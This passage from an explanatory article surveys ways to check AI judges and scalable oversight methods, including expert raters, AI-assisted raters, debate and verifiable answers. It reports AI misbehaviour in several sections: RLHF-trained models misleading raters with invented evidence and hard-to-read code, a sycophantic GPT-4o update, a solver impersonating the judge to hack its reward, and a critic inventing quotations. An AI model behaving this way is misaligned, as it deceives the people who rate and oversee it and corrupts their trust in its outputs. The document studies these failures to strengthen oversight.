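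| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued for them more consistently. Some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote, and their tangled structure made the errors harder to find by reading the code.

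Later work casts doubt on how well this represents ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the start of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text.

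When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both models the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the setup with the general preference model and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters often lack time to check a long text. Their human results still show that people can miss errors in outputs trained to sound convincing, but are weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

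Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as extremely sycophantic, validated implausible claims, including a user's claim to be God. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading. Rising approval is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more truthful, and a judge that learned to predict approval would have the same weakness.

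### Expert raters

The simplest remedy is to use raters who know more and have more time. This assumes that their expertise covers the point in dispute. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist, who admitted to not being an expert in the analysis procedure, accepted three criticisms of the same paper because they seemed reasonable. These three were among 40 AI criticisms that scientists marked as correct without giving a specific reason. For such items, the expert label may measure how plausible a criticism sounds, which is the problem the evaluator was using experts to avoid.

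Experts can also apply a different standard from other people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't help.

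The experts are probably the better guide on factual criteria, such as whether a summary matches its source. For fluency or relevance, an evaluator first has to decide whose views should count, and calling one group "expert" doesn't settle that if the summaries are meant for the other group.

Expert time also limits this check. In EuroExec, an expert needed about five hours to grade six long answers to one question. Expert time is therefore best spent on a random sample of outputs, plus the cases where an error would do the most harm.

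### Raters with AI assistance

An AI assistant can search for evidence or point out possible flaws while a person makes the final decision. It can help only if it finds something the person would have missed and the person can tell good advice from bad.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's replies. They built an AI rater that searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. When its confidence was 62% or less, people decided instead.

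| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater if confident, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
| The same, but people saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

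Raters' accuracy depended heavily on what the assistant showed them. Seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy on those 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when it was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the assistant every time.

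The last gain in the table, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may come partly from practice, because many of the people who saw the evidence had done the task before. In a later round, people without assistance had improved so much that evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. An evaluator therefore has to keep testing whether the assistance helps.

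The method also doesn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the reported accuracies, about 125 of the roughly 167 errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy were in sentences where the AI was confident, so no person checked them. The evaluator could find such errors by having people check a random sample of confident verdicts.

AI assistance can also help reviewers in professional settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied how people review requests for a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that provided citations raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Citations help because reviewers can check them against the document.

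The evidence for critics that write objections is less certain. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which CriticGPT, a model that critiques other models' answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critics that find more real problems also tend to invent more false ones.

The check is weakest when the assistant shares the judge's errors. Suppose a judge gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts wrong. An assistant that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, would object to about 90 of those 100. If it instead repeats 70 of the judge's mistakes, it would object to only 30. On the other 70, the rater sees two systems agree and may become more confident in the wrong answer. Because strong models often make the same mistakes, an evaluator should choose an assistant by how many of the judge's known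 errors it catches, not by its overall accuracy.

*EduPanel* (2026) uses a design that can reveal whether raters rely too much on an AI assistant. Twelve experts rated teaching videos on their own, then again with AI scores, 26 of which the researchers had replaced with scores that were wrong by at least two points. The experts knew the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. Comparing the two rounds shows how often raters follow bad advice. However, the researchers chose errors that raters could spot by checking the video, so catching them wouldn't show that raters can catch subtler ones.

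### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides. To check a strong AI judge, the two models would debate its verdict. The method assumes that recognizing a good objection is easier than finding one. Most of the evidence comes from debates about answers to questions, so it applies only indirectly to checking a judge's verdicts.

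Early results on debate were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped in studies where the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little or no gain when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason in five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, the judge also heard from a second copy of the stronger model, which acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model defending the solution. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 is a measure of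 accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
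| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judges also did less checking of their own. Among the correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B that the researchers reviewed, the model did its own check in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but an evaluator can test both conditions before relying on debate.

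Later rebuttals added almost nothing, so a single independent critique may be enough. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions rather than inventing faults. If a critic misses the same errors as the model it is checking, the weaker judge doesn't get the objection it needs.

Debate may help people more consistently than it helps weak AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technical topics on which about half of the participants began with a false general belief. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy on two-choice questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from only one side did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence,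 gave 65.3% accuracy.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Letting copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts didn't help. In groups of three, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In groups of seven judges drawn from five models, judges in the minority were more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a right answer. This supports using different models, although earlier studies found that models from different developers also share errors.

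Debate can also protect a judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique written by a copy of the model being trained. If 75% of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

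Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly.

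The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic could learn to recognize correct solutions but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. Persuasive arguments may be even harder to resist on matters of taste, where no calculation can settle the dispute.

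An adversarial format isn't always best. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and then presented the result to a judge. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. The method can fail when both models hold the same false belief, because the judge sees only their agreement. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing people opposing AI arguments about a sentence neither helped nor harmed them.

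### Answers that can be checked independently

For some tasks, an evaluator can check the judge without relying on raters. A program can run code against tests, compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or check a formal proof. Comparing the judge's verdicts with these results measures its accuracy directly. If raters label the same items without seeing the results, the evaluator can also find which mistakes the judge shares with them.

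This check requires a correct answer key. Debates led Elasky and colleagues to find mismatches between a coding benchmark's instructions and its tests. The answer key must also cover what matters. Wen and colleagues describe an incorrect program that passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer, so a judge that only compares answers may be unable to assess an explanation.

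The larger problem is knowing how far a benchmark result applies to other tasks. A judge that recognizes 95% of wrong mathematical answers may still miss a flawed causal claim in a medical report. Verifying parts of the real task, such as the report's citations, calculations and quotations, is safer than relying on a separate benchmark, but these checks don't show whether the report's tone is right.

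### From easy cases to hard ones

Sometimes people can label easy cases accurately but not hard ones. Developers can then train a judge on the easy cases and test it on hard ones whose answers took more time or effort to get, for example from experts with unlimited time or from later events. If the judge's accuracy holds up as difficulty increases, developers have some reason to trust it on slightly harder cases.

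A related method, weak-to-strong supervision, trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Elasky et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study by Burns and colleagues as evidence that such labels can bring out abilities the weaker model lacks. But weak labels contain mistakes, which the strong model may learn to reproduce. Training only on easy cases avoids many of those mistakes, though it teaches the judge nothing directly about difficult cases.

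The main danger is that the judge learns a shortcut that works only on easy cases. Suppose the correct answer to simple legal questions nearly always cites the most recent statute. A judge could learn to reward recent citations and score very well on these questions, but it would fail on a difficult question where an older law still applies. Testing the judge on additional easy examples wouldn't expose the problem, and neither would using an assistant trained on the same examples.

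In the studies described earlier, judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer ones, and people and judges often found different cases hard, so an evaluator can't assume that a case is easy for the judge because it is easy for people. EuroExec reports a similar result for answering questions, where Fable 5 did best overall but came second on the hardest ones.

This method also needs some hard cases with trustworthy answers, and those may differ from the cases that nobody can settle. On questions of taste, a case may be hard because people disagree about it. Training on easy cases can't reveal the correct answer to such a case, because there is none apart from what those people would decide.

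### What to conclude from a disagreement

Arnal and colleagues treat a judge's disagreement with human experts as a fault in the judge. In their study, DeepSeek v4-Pro agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.47 between the judge's preference rankings and an expert's, compared with 0.34 between two experts'. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and an expert ordered about 74% of pairs of answers the same way, compared with about 67% for two experts. The researchers still reject the conclusion that the judge represents experts better than another expert would. They point out that it overrated the best models, underrated the worst ones and missed the variety in human opinion.

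The paper's explanation for the judge's high agreement is incomplete, because exaggerating the differences between scores doesn't change τ if the order stays the same. The judge and the experts also ranked the six models identically by average rubric score. The judge may have been less erratic than a single expert. Exaggerated scores would still matter for a pass mark, though, and a judge that gives the typical opinion would poorly represent the full range of opinions when people want different things.

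A stronger reason to side with people by default is that otherwise a judge's defenders could blame every disagreement on the raters, and no human label would count as evidence against the judge. Whoever wants to overrule people should therefore bear the burden of proof, especially when the judge would approve something dangerous or its verdict would be used as the reward in training.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) takes the other position and proposes keeping conflicting human and AI judgments visible so that someone can investigate them, instead of reconciling them automatically. The best reason to do this is that either side may be wrong, and a rule that always favors people would discard the judge's correct objections. In the example with 1,000 questions, the accurate judge disagrees with raters 340 times and is right in 270 of those cases (79%). Counting every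 disagreement as a judge error would put its error rate at 34%, when it is actually 10%.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a small model that learned from a larger one to decide which home-care workers to contact about a job. The two models disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, sided with the small model in 48 of those cases and with the larger model in 29. If the larger model's decisions had been the only reference, all 77 disagreements would have counted as the small model's errors. The study shows that a reference can be wrong more often than the system it is supposed to check, but it doesn't show that AI judges usually beat human raters, because the reference decisions came from a model and only one scheduler reviewed the disagreements.

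The scheduler also reviewed 115 cases on which the models agreed. Reviewing only disagreements would miss every shared error. The copying judge in the earlier example never disagrees with raters, so such a review would find none of its 300 errors.

Ideally, the investigator should see the evidence before seeing either verdict. In the peer-review study, four people who scored a paper after reading an AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper, we can't tell whether the critique caused the scores to converge, but the researchers treat this kind of influence as a risk.

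When a judge and its raters disagree about a question of fact, a company can follow the raters' verdict while it investigates, then correct whichever side was wrong. When they disagree about a question of taste, the investigation may show that the raters misunderstood the question or rushed their answers, and the company can ask people again. If people understand the choice and still disagree with the judge, the judge is wrong about what they want.
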